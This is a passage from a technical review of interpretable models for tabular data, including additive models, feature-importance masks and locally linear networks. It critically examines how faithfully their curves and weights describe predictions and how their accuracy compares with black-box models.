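Suppose three trees use debt. The first subtracts 1.0 above 40%, the second adds 0.5 below 30%, and the third subtracts 0.5 above 40%. Their total is +0.5 below 30%, 0 between 30% and 40%, and −1.5 above 40%. The average over all applicants is −0.3. Subtracting this average from each value and adding it to the constant gives +0.8, +0.3 and −1.2, which is the debt curve in the lender's table.

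According to Agarwal and colleagues, an accurate EBM can need millions of trees for each curve. The number of trees doesn't make the model harder to read, because the finished model needs only a table of points for each feature. The boosted model in Li and Sun's comparison is much smaller, with 100 trees, but its trees mix features, so they can't be collapsed into a separate curve for each feature.

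Training repeatedly cycles through the features, one at a time. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* documentation explains that each tree makes only a very small correction, so the order of the features doesn't matter. With large corrections, training would assign most of the shared effect of two overlapping features to whichever came first. The method also trains on many random samples of the data and averages the results. Its accuracy is close to that of Neural Additive Models.

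### SparXnet: choosing the features first

With hundreds of features, one curve per feature is too many. *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee* (Ledent and Liu, 2025) introduces SparXnet, which has a fixed number of pathways that each learn which feature to use. Each pathway starts with a weighted average of all the features. The weights come from a softmax whose temperature falls during training, so ideally one weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0. A small network then turns the selected feature into a curve, and the model multiplies each pathway's curve by a final weight and adds up the results.

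In a test with one real feature and two noise features, the pathway gave the real one a weight of more than 0.9999. Ledent and Liu acknowledge that the softmax doesn't always select a single feature. If a pathway puts 80% of its weight on debt and 20% on account age, its curve describes a blend of the two, and a jump in the curve is not a threshold for either feature.

The "guarantee" in the title is a limit on how much training data the model needs. That amount grows in proportion to the number of selected features, but only logarithmically with the total number. It also grows with the square of the steepest slope the curves may have. Ledent and Liu illustrate their model's readability with a sudden rise in heart disease risk at a blood pressure of 120 mm Hg, but the guarantee is weakest for sudden rises like this.

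Their worked example is a credit-risk model with six pathways. They identify three significant features (age, length of employment, and the loan as a share of income), with final weights of 0.129, 0.114 and 0.088, and write that the other three can be excluded. But they then explain one applicant's high risk by the loan's grade and purpose, which are not among the three. The final weights are also a poor guide to importance, because doubling a curve's height and halving its weight leaves the model unchanged. The range of the weighted curve would be a better measure.

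This example model has an AUC of 0.82, which Ledent and Liu call comparable to the alternatives. But in their own results for the same dataset, the weakest alternative scores 0.849 and SparXnet averages 0.910, so the example is noticeably worse than the average SparXnet model. They also report that SparXnet is among the top three of six methods on all six datasets, but it is fourth on heart disease, with 0.853.

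The Neural Additive Model in this comparison scores 0.546 on heart disease, while logistic regression scores 0.945. An additive network can match logistic regression by learning a straight line for each feature, so poor training probably caused the low score. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether selecting features first improves an additive network.

### Exact curves and what causes the outcome

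Agarwal and colleagues correctly call their curves "an exact description" of how the model computes a prediction. A reader who looks up each feature's value on its curve and adds the results gets the model's score, without using a second function to approximate it. A black-box model can be plotted in a similar way, often by varying one feature while holding the others at their averages, but the plot doesn't describe the model exactly. Di Cecco (2026) points out in *The Quadrilateral Loss* that the plot's shape can depend on where the other features are held. In an additive model, changing those values only moves the whole curve up or down.

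Exactness also makes the model easy to edit. Agarwal and colleagues trained a model on the Broward County reoffending data, and its curve for race assigned higher risk to Black defendants. They suggest setting that curve to zero after training, because if race were left out from the start, features correlated with it might absorb its effect. Removing the curve lowers the AUC but doesn't change the average score, because the curve averages zero.

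Like Lipton's weight on vaccination, an exact curve doesn't show that the feature causes the outcome. In a well-known case that Di Cecco recounts, Rich Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on pneumonia patients and found that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Di Cecco calls this an artefact of triage. Presumably the hospitals treated patients with asthma more urgently, so more of them survived. A doctor who used the curve to send asthma patients home would have put them in danger. A black box could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

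### What a sum of curves cannot represent

Suppose borrowers repay when their income and their debt are in the same currency, and default when the currencies differ.

| | Debt in dollars | Debt in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Income in dollars | Repays | Defaults |
| Income in euros | Defaults | Repays |

This pattern is called exclusive-or. In an additive model, the scores of the two groups that repay add up to the same total as the scores of the two groups that default, because each total contains both income terms and both debt terms once. The totals would differ if both repaying groups scored above the lender's limit and both defaulting groups scored below it, so the model must misclassify at least one group. If the four groups are equally large, knowing only one of the two currencies doesn't help predict repayment, and the best curves are flat.

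Di Cecco turns this into a general test, which swaps the value of one feature between two cases and compares their total score before and after. Di Cecco proves that a model is additive exactly when the totals match for every feature and every pair of possible cases.

Some combinations of conditions don't need an interaction, which is an effect of two or more features that separate curves can't express. For example, a single box is a list of cuts that a case must pass, and an additive model can make exactly the same decisions. It gives each feature 0 points if it passes its cut and −1 if it fails, and accepts any case whose total is above −0.5. CABIN's product of soft thresholds also becomes additive when one takes its logarithm, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) discusses this effect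 of logarithms and concludes that the logarithm of a product contains no interaction.

House prices are harder to model with one curve per feature. In Agarwal and colleagues' model of Californian prices, the longitude curve jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, but it gives the same score to every place at a given longitude, along the whole length of the state. Because the model adds separate scores for latitude and longitude, the two cities' combined location score must equal that of two other places, the same constraint as for the currencies. These places are the point in the Pacific west of Los Angeles and due south of San Francisco, and the desert near the Nevada border due north of Los Angeles. If both cities have high scores, at least one of these places must too.

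Di Cecco argues that when the true pattern has interactions between features, the best additive fit may need very jagged curves to compensate for leaving them out. Such a curve still shows exactly how the feature contributes to the model's output, but its jumps may not be meaningful thresholds for that feature alone.

### Adding pairs

The usual remedy is to add terms that depend on two features, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a reader can view as a heat map. A single pair term solves the currency problem completely. Seet and colleagues note that most real-world functions of several variables need such terms.

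Caruana (2020) describes in a tutorial how EBMs choose which pairs of features to model together. The program first trains the single-feature curves and freezes them. It then calculates the remaining error, uses a quick heuristic called FAST to rank every possible pair by how well it fits that error, and trains terms for as many of the top pairs as the user wants.

The benefit of including pairs depends heavily on the data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared EBMs with and without them. The first two rows of the table give the typical error (lower is better), and the others give AUC.

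| Dataset | EBM, single curves | EBM with pairs | BAM, 15 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 99.8 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| Californian house prices | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.589 |
| Titanic survival | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.869 |
| Income (Adult) | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.912 |
| Diabetes | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 |

Pairs halve the error on bicycle rentals, presumably because features such as the hour and the type of day interact. Commuters ride at eight in the morning on working days but not on Sundays. On the income and diabetes data, pairs add almost nothing, so a reader could do without them.

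On house prices, adding pairwise interactions to an EBM lowers its squared error by 29%. Interactions helped much less in a small network that Di Cecco trained on the same data with a penalty on interactions. A weak penalty removed 91% of them and raised the squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378, and a fully additive network had an error of about 0.39. Most of the network's interactions were evidently unnecessary, but since pairs helped the EBM so much more, the network had probably missed many of the useful ones.

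D features form D(D − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for 10 features and 4,950 for 100. Koike used InterpretML's default of five pairs per feature, which gives 65 of the 78 possible pairs for the 13 features of the bicycle data. A reader therefore has to read 13 curves and 65 heat maps. Koike also says the heat maps are too irregular to check against expert knowledge.

BAM, Koike's alternative, makes every term a single smooth hill or valley over two features that it selects during training. A version with three terms predicts survival on the Titanic. For one passenger, the constant of −0.010 and terms of 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097 add up to about −1.92, so the model correctly predicts death. Nearly all of that comes from the second term, a valley centred on older passengers in third class. This simplicity makes BAM less accurate on house prices, where its 15 terms do worse than an EBM's eight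 single curves. The trained model also depends on the random starting point, so Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the one that fits best, which means readers don't see the other nine.

Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, found that networks with every possible pair of features ran out of memory above about 100 features. They let the network choose its features and pairs, much as SparXnet does. On guillermo, a dataset with 4,296 features, a network with 50 single curves and 50 pairs (100 plots to read) reached an accuracy of 79.1%. With 500 of each (1,000 plots), accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 77.4% for a multilayer perceptron and 82.0% for boosted trees.

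Choosing the right feature pairs matters more when a reader will accept only a few. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) chose combinations using TabPFN, a large network pretrained on artificial tables. They fit TabPFN to the data, measured which features it combined for each case, and gave the most frequent combinations to an EBM. Across 79 small datasets, the method's average rank among nine methods was 3.5 on regression and 3.1 on classification, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for FAST. Ranks don't show how much accuracy improved. Some of the selected terms also involve three features, which don't fit in an ordinary heat map.

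Di Cecco's results give reason for caution about choosing pairs this way. In 20 training runs, the size of a feature's interactions early in training correlated only weakly with how much of them remained after the penalty (average rank correlation 0.25). A simpler model may therefore not need interactions that look large in a black box.

### One model, several displays

Pair terms weaken the claim that the curves describe the model exactly, because the same model can have several equally exact descriptions. Suppose an applicant scores 1 with both low debt and no late payments, and 0 otherwise. Here are three ways to write that score, with the terms in the order constant, debt, late payments, pair.

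| Applicant | Display A | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt, no late payments | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 |
| Low debt, late payments | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 |
| High debt, no late payments | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 | 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 |
| High debt, late payments | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 |

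Each applicant gets the same score from all three displays. In display A, debt has no effect of its own and only the combination counts. In display B, low debt is worth a full point. Lengerich and colleagues, who give a similar example, call such interpretations contradictory.

They propose a rule that leaves only one display. Every row and every column of a pair term must average zero, so that the pair contains nothing a single curve could express. In display A, the pair term's low-debt row contains 1 and 0. Its average is 0.5, so 0.5 moves from the row to the debt curve, leaving 0.5 and −0.5. The column for no late payments now contains 0.5 and 0, so its average of 0.25 moves to the curve for late payments, as does the other column's average of −0.25. Finally, moving the debt curve's average to the constant centres the curve and gives display C. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*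 (2024) applies the same rule to other tree models.

The change can be large on real data. When Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees with two levels of splits to imitate COMPAS scores, the correction reversed the sign of many single-feature effects. On California housing data, the uncorrected heat map showed the highest land prices in the Pacific Ocean. EBMs need less correction because they train the single-feature curves first. But on another intensive-care dataset, the correction significantly altered an EBM's curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function.

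The averages in the rule also depend on who is in the data. In display C, the four kinds of applicant are equally common. If debt and late payments are independent, the range of the debt curve equals the share of applicants with no late payments. That range is 0.5 in display C, but it would be 0.9 for a lender whose applicants nearly all pay on time and 0.1 for one whose applicants rarely do. All three lenders could be using the same model, with the same score for each applicant. Lengerich and colleagues therefore want anyone who interprets such a curve to state which population it is based on. They found that the choice of population changed the strength of the effects in the COMPAS model, but not their signs.

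## Feature weights and whether they describe the model

An additive model doesn't store a weight for each feature, so a reader has to work one out from its curves. Some other networks do store a number for each feature, which their designers present as the feature's importance. Training adjusts that number along with the rest of the network, and the number can mislead if another part of the network can cancel its effect.

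### LCF's importance scores

Li and Sun put an importance layer in front of LCF's cuts. Each feature has a trainable number, and a softmax converts these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1. The network multiplies each standardized feature x by its score s before applying the soft threshold, which becomes

σ(wsx − b)

so the cut is at x = b/(ws). When LCF classifies new cases, it ignores any feature whose score is below 5% of the average. With four features the average score is 0.25, so the limit is 0.0125.

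Gradient descent adjusts the scores during training. For each feature, let δ be the rate at which the loss would rise if that feature's score rose. The gradient for feature k's trainable number is

s_k × (δ_k − (s₁δ₁ + s₂δ₂ + …))

The part in brackets compares the feature with a weighted average of all the features. Training lowers the number if this part is positive and raises it if negative. Because the scores add up to 1, one can rise only if others fall. Li and Sun interpret a high δ as a sign that the feature's predictions don't match the labels, and they present the final scores as a measure of each feature's role.

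### One cut, many possible scores

The soft threshold depends on w and s only through their product. Suppose b = 2. With s = 0.2 and w = 10, the soft threshold is σ(2x − 2) and the cut is at x = 1. With s = 0.8 and w = 2.5, the soft threshold is again σ(2x − 2). The two networks treat every case identically, but the second displays an importance four times as high. This works for all the features at once, since any positive scores that add up to 1 are compatible with any set of cuts, provided each w is adjusted to keep its product with s the same.

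Training doesn't remove the ambiguity. From the formulas, δ equals w/s times the gradient for w. Once training has found the best w for each feature, those gradients are zero, so every δ is zero too and the scores stop changing. Their final values depend on the starting point and the path training took. SparXnet's final weights are ambiguous in the same way. CABIN avoids the problem by fixing each weight at 1 or −1.

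The one exception is the 5% limit. A score below it removes a cut, which does change the classifier.

In Li and Sun's tests, the scores still broadly reflected how informative the features were. One synthetic dataset has three features whose signal and background centres are 2, 4 and 6 units apart, with the same spread. The parallel strategy scored these features in order of separation, and the sequential strategy produced much the same ranking. Features with no information generally scored close to zero.

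A possible reason is that a more informative feature needs a steeper soft threshold. On the first synthetic dataset, the parallel strategy gave the two features with one-sided cuts scores of 0.184 and 0.181, and the two with two-sided cuts 0.317 and 0.318. The best-fitting steepness works out to about 2.8 for each feature in the first pair and 5.1 for each in the second, or 0.18 and 0.32 of the total per feature. The close match suggests that training left the weights w about equal, so the scores reflect differences in steepness. Li and Sun don't print the weights, so this is only an inference. Steepness has no effect on the finished model, which uses hard cuts.

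### When the scores go wrong

Another of Li and Sun's datasets has one useful feature and two useless ones. In the parallel strategy, the average score of one useless feature was right at the 5% limit, so LCF dropped it in some of the ten training runs and kept it in others. Accuracy was 81.4 ± 6.8%, while the sequential strategy had a steady 84.0%. Only one feature carries any information, so no run could do much better than 84%. For the average to be 81.4% with that much variation, at least one run must have had an accuracy of about 66% or less. Keeping a useless cut could easily cause this, since a cut that rejects a random half of all cases lowers accuracy from 84% to 67%.

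The same useless feature's score fell to zero in a dataset with seven features. Li and Sun explain that a feature's score depends on how its δ compares with the others', so the score changes with the other features in the dataset.

The mismatch is clearer in the jet data. LCF had to distinguish jets produced by pairs of W bosons from ordinary jets, using six features. In the sequential strategy, the first two cuts removed most of the background. The cut on one later feature, which measures how much a jet looks like two narrow sprays instead of one, covered the feature's full range and so removed almost nothing. Yet the feature's score was well above zero and about equal to that of another feature. Li and Sun attribute this to the feature's moderate loss during training, since scores go to zero for features that produce a high loss. This explanation implies that the score reflects the training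 loss rather than how much the cut removes.

A reader could measure how much that cut matters by removing it and counting the collisions whose classification changes. Li and Sun also use the scores to choose which features to keep, and a rough ranking may be good enough for that.

### TabNet's masks

*TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) describes a network that calculates new feature weights for every case. At each of several steps, it produces a mask, a set of weights that add up to 1, many of them exactly zero. It multiplies the features by the mask and passes the result through a small network. Part of the output goes towards the prediction, and the rest helps to calculate the next mask.

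TabNet combines the masks into one importance figure per feature. It weights each step's mask by the sum of that step's positive outputs, adds the weighted masks together and rescales the totals so they sum to 1.

Arık and Pfister note that a mask weight would correspond to the feature's importance if the network after the mask were linear. The network isn't linear, and even if it were, the mask weight alone wouldn't give the feature's importance, because a linear network has coefficients of its own. As in LCF, only the product of the two would matter, so a feature with a mask weight of 0.1 and a coefficient of 9 would count as much as one with a mask weight of 0.9 and a coefficient of 1. In a linear network, one could still compare the same feature's mask weight between two cases, because its coefficient would be the same in both.

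A feature with a mask weight of zero contributes nothing directly at that step. It can still have an indirect effect, because TabNet calculates each mask from information it processed earlier. In one of the paper's synthetic datasets, the answer depends on features 1 and 2 for some cases and on features 3 to 6 for others, and feature 11 determines which. A network could use feature 11 only to choose the mask, so that feature 11 affects the answer only indirectly.

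The combined figure also leaves out the last layer, which multiplies the summed outputs by another set of weights. Suppose step 1 produces the outputs (5, 0), step 2 produces (0, 1), and the last layer's weights are 0 and 3. The final score is 3, all of it from step 2. But step 1's outputs sum to 5 and step 2's sum to 1, so the combined mask assigns 83% of the importance to the features from step 1. *Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data* (2023) uses a simpler formula that adds the masks without weighting the steps. Two people could therefore report different importances for the same trained network.

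*InterpreTabNet* (Si, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) argues that TabNet's masks are hard to read because they are often dense and overlap from step to step. Its modified model draws each mask at random from a distribution that favours single features, and training rewards differences between masks. Accuracy was higher than the original TabNet's on four of seven datasets and lower on three, by up to 3.3 percentage points. The new masks are easier to read, but a sparse mask can be just as wrong about the network as a dense one. Si and colleagues judge the masks by criteria such as the number of features selected, which concern only how a mask looks.

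### A linear model for every case

Other networks generate a complete linear model for each case. *On the Effectiveness of Interpretable Feedforward Neural Network* (Li, Fung and Abusitta, 2021) describes a deep network that takes the features as input and outputs a weight for each. Those weights are then used in an ordinary logistic regression, where a feature's contribution is its weight times its value. *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, 2024) uses the same idea, with a generated intercept and a penalty on the size of the weights. It calls the result an IMN and describes it as "both deep and linear".

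For the applicant with 42% debt, no late payments and twelve-year-old accounts, such a network might generate an intercept of 1.4 and weights of −0.05 per percentage point of debt, −0.4 per late payment and 0.1 per year of account age. The score is 1.4 − 2.1 − 0 + 1.2 = 0.5, and anyone can check the sum. But the weights come out of a deep network, so it is hard to tell why each percentage point of debt lowers this applicant's score by 0.05 when it might lower the next applicant's by 0.02.

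The weight also doesn't show what would happen if the applicant paid off some debt. Lowering debt to 32% should add 0.5 according to the displayed weight, but the network would generate a new intercept and new weights for the changed application. The true slope of the score f for feature j is

slope = w_j + (slope of the intercept) + x₁ × (slope of w₁) + x₂ × (slope of w₂) + …

where each slope on the right is the rate at which that generated number changes with feature j. The display contains only the first term.

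Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, show that a network's weights can hide a feature's influence even when its predictions are correct. Suppose the true answer is x₁ + 3x₂. At the point (2, 4), the answer is 14. The network could generate the weights 1 and 3, but it could also generate 7 and 0, since 7 × 2 = 14. At (2, 5), the answer is 17, and the network could generate 8.5 and 0. If it continued like this, it would predict perfectly while always giving x₂ a weight of 0, which would wrongly suggest that x₂ never matters.

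The original IMN penalizes the total size of the weights, and Hammer and colleagues argue that this encourages such solutions. Their own example doesn't quite fit, because the true weights have a total size of 4 and the false ones 7. But weights of 0 and 3.5 also give a score of 14, with a total size of only 3.5. For a given score, the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the largest input. The intercept acts like an input that always equals 1, so for a case whose standardized features are all smaller than 1, using the intercept alone gives the smallest penalty.

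That is roughly what happened when Hammer and colleagues trained an IMN on 2,000 artificial cases. The table shows the generated numbers for one case.

| | True function | Original IMN | IMN with new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Effect of first feature | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Effect of second feature | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Test error | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

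The original network's predictions are nearly as good as possible, but its weights suggest that neither feature has any effect.

The new penalty creates artificial points between a case and its neighbours, then compares the network's prediction at each point with the prediction from the case's own weights. In the earlier example, the weights 7 and 0 predict 14 at (2, 5), where the network outputs 17, so the squared error is 9. The weights 1 and 3 give no error. Hammer and colleagues report that the penalty also improved accuracy over the original IMN on a set of public datasets. Their claim that it guarantees faithful explanations is too strong, because a penalty only discourages mismatches. For classification, the neighbours come from the same class as the case, so the penalty may do less to check a rejected applicant's weights in the direction of approved applicants, which is the direction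 that matters most to the person rejected.

Kadra and colleagues had tested something similar on two interlocking crescents of points, which their network classified perfectly. They used the straight boundary generated for each point to classify the nearest points from each class. The boundaries classified 84% of these points correctly with 10 neighbours and 77% with 200. The generated models therefore apply to nearby cases to some extent, although the training didn't require it. The design can lead to the collapse that Hammer and colleagues found, but it doesn't always do so.

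### Models that consult the training table

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, take a table of labelled cases as input and predict the labels of new cases without further training. Two teams have replaced the last stage of one such model, TabICL, with a readable one.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents a method called TICL³. It first fits one linear model to a foundation model's predictions across the whole dataset. For each new case, it then finds the 400 training cases that the foundation model represents most similarly, and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases. The prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs. TICL³'s coefficients are fitted to a whole neighbourhood of cases, so they can't collapse as freely as an IMN's, which only have to produce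 the right answer at a single point.

The foundation model still chooses the neighbours and supplies the predictions that the linear models imitate. Eisenberg and colleagues therefore warn that a coefficient of zero doesn't mean the prediction is independent of the feature. A faster variant of their method prepares a set of regional linear models in advance and blends them according to the foundation model's representation of the case. On one collection of 69 datasets, its accuracy was 85.5%, against 85.6% for the main version. But for 44% of the cases in their tests on real data, every coefficient for the predicted class was zero, so the display shows no feature having any effect, and the prediction depends entirely on the opaque choice of regions. Eisenberg and colleagues so don't recommend this variant for explanations.

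*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) puts the weights on training cases instead of features. Its method, KernelICL, predicts with a weighted average of the training cases' known answers, and gives more weight to cases that are closer to the new case in the foundation model's representation. If the lender's model gives equal weight to five past applicants, four of whom repaid, it predicts an 80% chance of repayment.

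The most accurate settings use far more than five cases. Miftachov and colleagues measure the effective number of cases with a formula that gives 5 for five equal weights. Across 55 datasets, this number averaged between 12% and 29% of the training set, which would be 120 to 290 past applicants for a lender with 1,000. Limiting the average to five neighbours lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 81.3%.

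A loan officer can look up those five applicants, but the weights don't show what made them similar. On a diabetes dataset, Miftachov and colleagues worked this out indirectly by comparing the neighbours KernelICL chose with those chosen by ordinary distance. Relative to the other measurements, KernelICL's neighbours were much closer in blood glucose and body mass index. This is reassuring because both are major risk factors for diabetes, but it is a post-hoc analysis of a representation that remains opaque.

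### Testing by deletion

The usual test of feature weights is to delete features and measure how the prediction changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two versions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the features with the highest weights, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain. The paper also lists a third test, which checks whether the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference value. This test is less useful because some methods pass it automatically. The false weights 7 and 0 also pass, since their contributions add up to 14.

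Many comparisons on tabular data correlate the weights with changes in the prediction. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes one such measure, which ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means complete agreement.

Deleting a feature from a table is hard because zero is often a real value. A debt of zero, for example, means that the applicant has no debt, not that the debt is unknown. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) therefore replaces features with their average or with random noise. Either choice can create an applicant unlike any in the training data, especially when features are correlated, and the network's output for such an applicant may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones. For this reason, the definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*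 (2026) requires that the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way, a condition that few of the models above would meet.

Another test, ROAR, removes the feature from the whole dataset and retrains the model. The inputs then match the training data, but the test measures a new model, which may have learned to use other features instead. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) adds that ROAR measures importance for the dataset as a whole, not for a single case. In its own ROAR comparison on real data, the explanation methods' AUCs were within about 1.7% of each other.

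Kadra and colleagues ran both kinds of test on three artificial datasets. The table shows correlations for their IMN, TabNet's masks, a version of SHAP applied to an ordinary network, and random weights.

| | Linear | Non-linear | Piecewise | Linear, retrained | Non-linear, retrained | Piecewise, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.004 | −0.079 | 0.091 | −0.039 | 0.050 | −0.055 |
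| TabNet | 0.138 | 0.161 | 0.058 | 0.041 | −0.001 | 0.072 |
| IMN | 0.987 | 0.621 | 0.841 | 0.639 | 0.027 | 0.404 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.981 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.550 | −0.036 | 0.426 |

TabNet's masks do little better than random weights. This result may be partly unfair to them, because a mask is never negative and so can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. A test that counts direction would penalize a mask even if it ranked the features well by size. The IMN does very well on linear data, where its weights don't need to change between cases, but clearly worse than SHAP on the other two datasets. On the non-linear data with retraining, random weights scored higher than all eight methods that Kadra and colleagues tested, so that column can't be used to tell good weights from bad ones.

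In another test, on census data about income, removing only the IMN's top feature lowered AUC more than removing only its second, and so on through its top features. The rankings from TabNet, SHAP, boosted trees and a decision tree didn't show this pattern. The test used only one dataset and measured average importance, which can be right even if the weights for individual people are wrong.

Some built-in attention weights pass a deletion test. *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models* (2024) reports that the performance of its network, sTabNet, drops sharply when features with high attention weights are removed, and concludes that these weights can serve as importance scores. The result is evidence that the network relies on its highest-weighted features, but it doesn't show that a feature with twice the weight matters twice as much.

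Deletion scores depend on the model as well as the weights. When Eisenberg and colleagues removed the local correction from TICL³, accuracy on ten datasets fell from 89.9% to 76.1%, but the deletion score rose from 0.53 to 0.61. Without the correction, the final model applies the same coefficients to every case and has no opaque part to disturb the pattern. A higher score can therefore mean that the model is simpler, so it is a poor reason to choose a less accurate one.

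### Testing against a known answer

Nobody knows the correct weights for real data, so researchers construct data whose correct weights they know. Li and colleagues made a benchmark in which each case has 1,000 yes-or-no features and belongs to a class if it contains one of that class's patterns, such as features 1 and 3 both being present. A case with none of these patterns belongs to a default class.

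In this design, a case belongs to the default class because certain features are absent. No method that multiplies weights by values can show this, because an absent feature has the value 0 and so contributes 0 whatever its weight. In the display, the decision can be attributed only to features that are present.

Eisenberg and colleagues used four artificial tasks in which different features determine the answer for different cases. Each method was given the number of relevant features and had to identify them. TICL³ had an average F1 of 0.54, better than the other readable models in the comparison. But four post-hoc methods applied to TabICL each scored higher than TICL³ on all four tasks. One of them, LIME, which fits a small linear model around each case, averaged 0.71.

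This doesn't prove that the post-hoc explanations were more faithful. A known answer describes the data, and a model can predict well without having learned it. An exact description of a model that relies on the wrong features would fail this test, and an explanation that happens to list the right features would pass even if the model didn't use them. The test is most informative when the model predicts almost perfectly, as it did for Hammer and colleagues. The model must then have learned something very close to the true function, so weights near zero can't describe how it responds to its inputs.

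Arık and Pfister offer indirect evidence of this type for TabNet. On one dataset where only a few features matter, a network given every feature had an AUC of 0.578, one given only the relevant features had 0.686, and TabNet had 0.682. TabNet must have learned to ignore most of the irrelevant features, but these results don't show how accurately its masks divide credit among the relevant ones.

### Testing by retraining

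If retraining a network from a new random starting point changes its feature weights, a reader can't treat any one set of weights as a fact about the data. *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (Uçar and Hajiramezanali, 2022) trained a network with a feature mask ten times on artificial data. One feature determined the answer for 45% of cases, another for 35% and a third for 20%. The order of the features differed slightly across the ten masks, and in some the 35% feature ranked third.

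This disagreement doesn't prove that the masks were unfaithful. Two trained networks can make similar predictions from different features, as Yang and colleagues' trees and the greedy trees did for breast cancer survival. Accurate displays of such networks should differ. LCF's scores have the opposite problem because they can differ between identical sets of cuts.

Agreement between training runs also doesn't prove much about whether the weights describe the model, because a method that always listed the features in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable. Eisenberg and colleagues measured a related kind of stability, between similar cases. The most stable of their ten methods, REAL-X, picked features from which a separate classifier could reproduce the model's prediction only 50% of the time. The figure was 89% for TICL³, which was much less stable.

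Uçar and Hajiramezanali averaged the parameters of the ten masks, and the averaged mask consistently ranked the three features in the right order. But it predicted worse than a single mask, so they trained one more mask and added it to the averaged one. The final network predicts with the combined mask, while the importance scores come from the averaged mask alone.

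## Accuracy against black-box models

A lender might accept a slightly less accurate classifier in exchange for a rule that anyone can check, but would first want to know how much accuracy it would lose. The published accuracy gaps vary widely. On the same 42 datasets, FLARE's macro F1 was about a point below CatBoost's, while GradTree's was almost 17 points below. This variation comes partly from the models and the data, and partly from how researchers set up the comparison, as the history of one LCF experiment shows.

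### LCF on simulated jets

In Li and Sun's jet test, each model had to distinguish simulated jets that came from pairs of W bosons from ordinary jets, using the jet's mass and five numbers that describe how its energy is distributed. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Model | Signal accepted | Background accepted | Accuracy | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 40,819 | 5,480 | 87.9% | 6.81 |
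| Boosted trees | 41,172 | 6,143 | 87.5% | 6.48 |
| LCF, sequential | 40,491 | 6,619 | 86.0% | 6.14 |
| LCF, parallel | 24,392 | 2,838 | 69.7% | 5.65 |

The sequential cuts are 1.9 points less accurate than the perceptron, a small loss in exchange for six readable cuts. The difference looks larger on the measures physicists care about. The sequential cuts let through 21% more background than the perceptron while accepting slightly less signal, and their significance is 10% lower.

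The parallel cuts let through the least background, but they also accept 40% less signal than the perceptron, because a jet must pass all six independently trained cuts. This strictness gave them the higher significance on most of the synthetic datasets, but not on this dataset. Li and Sun explain that cuts placed according to the original distributions remove less of the background here.

The two black-box models were small, and Li and Sun didn't report tuning them. Tuning might have widened the gap. LCF took about 40 seconds to train, compared with 34 for the perceptron and 18 for the trees.

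### A withdrawn claim of parity

The first version of Li and Sun's preprint contained a more favourable result. After the test with six features, they kept only the three with above-average importance scores (the jet's mass and two versions of a quantity called D₂) and retrained every model. The significance figures in the first version are about 80 times larger than those above because it calculated them from the raw test counts.

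| Model | Accuracy, six features | Accuracy, three features | Significance, six features | Significance, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 88.1% | 86.0% | 542.0 | 488.6 |
| Boosted trees | 87.5% | 85.7% | 521.5 | 488.0 |
| LCF, sequential | 86.0% | 83.7% | 494.7 | 475.8 |
| LCF, parallel | 69.5% | 80.3% | 453.9 | 533.5 |

Li and Sun concluded that the parallel LCF, once pruned in this way, outperformed both black boxes, with a significance of 533.5 against 488.0 and 488.6. But a physicist using a perceptron has no reason to drop half of its features, and with all six it had a significance of 542.0, higher than LCF's best.

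The other three models became less accurate with three features, so the discarded features contained useful information. The parallel LCF improved because a jet now had to pass three cuts instead of six. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the importance scores picked out the right features. In another experiment in the same version, Li and Sun kept four features that were not highly correlated with one another. The parallel LCF came last again, with a significance of 459.0 against the perceptron's 504.9.

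In the second version, Li and Sun dropped these experiments and described LCF as "less performant than the baseline models" on the jet data. They removed the claim from the abstract in the third version. The abstract still states that LCF "initially underperforms" the black boxes, although no later improvement follows. (The file stored as version 4 contains the text of version 1, so anyone who opens it will find the old claim.)

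### Working out the size of the test set

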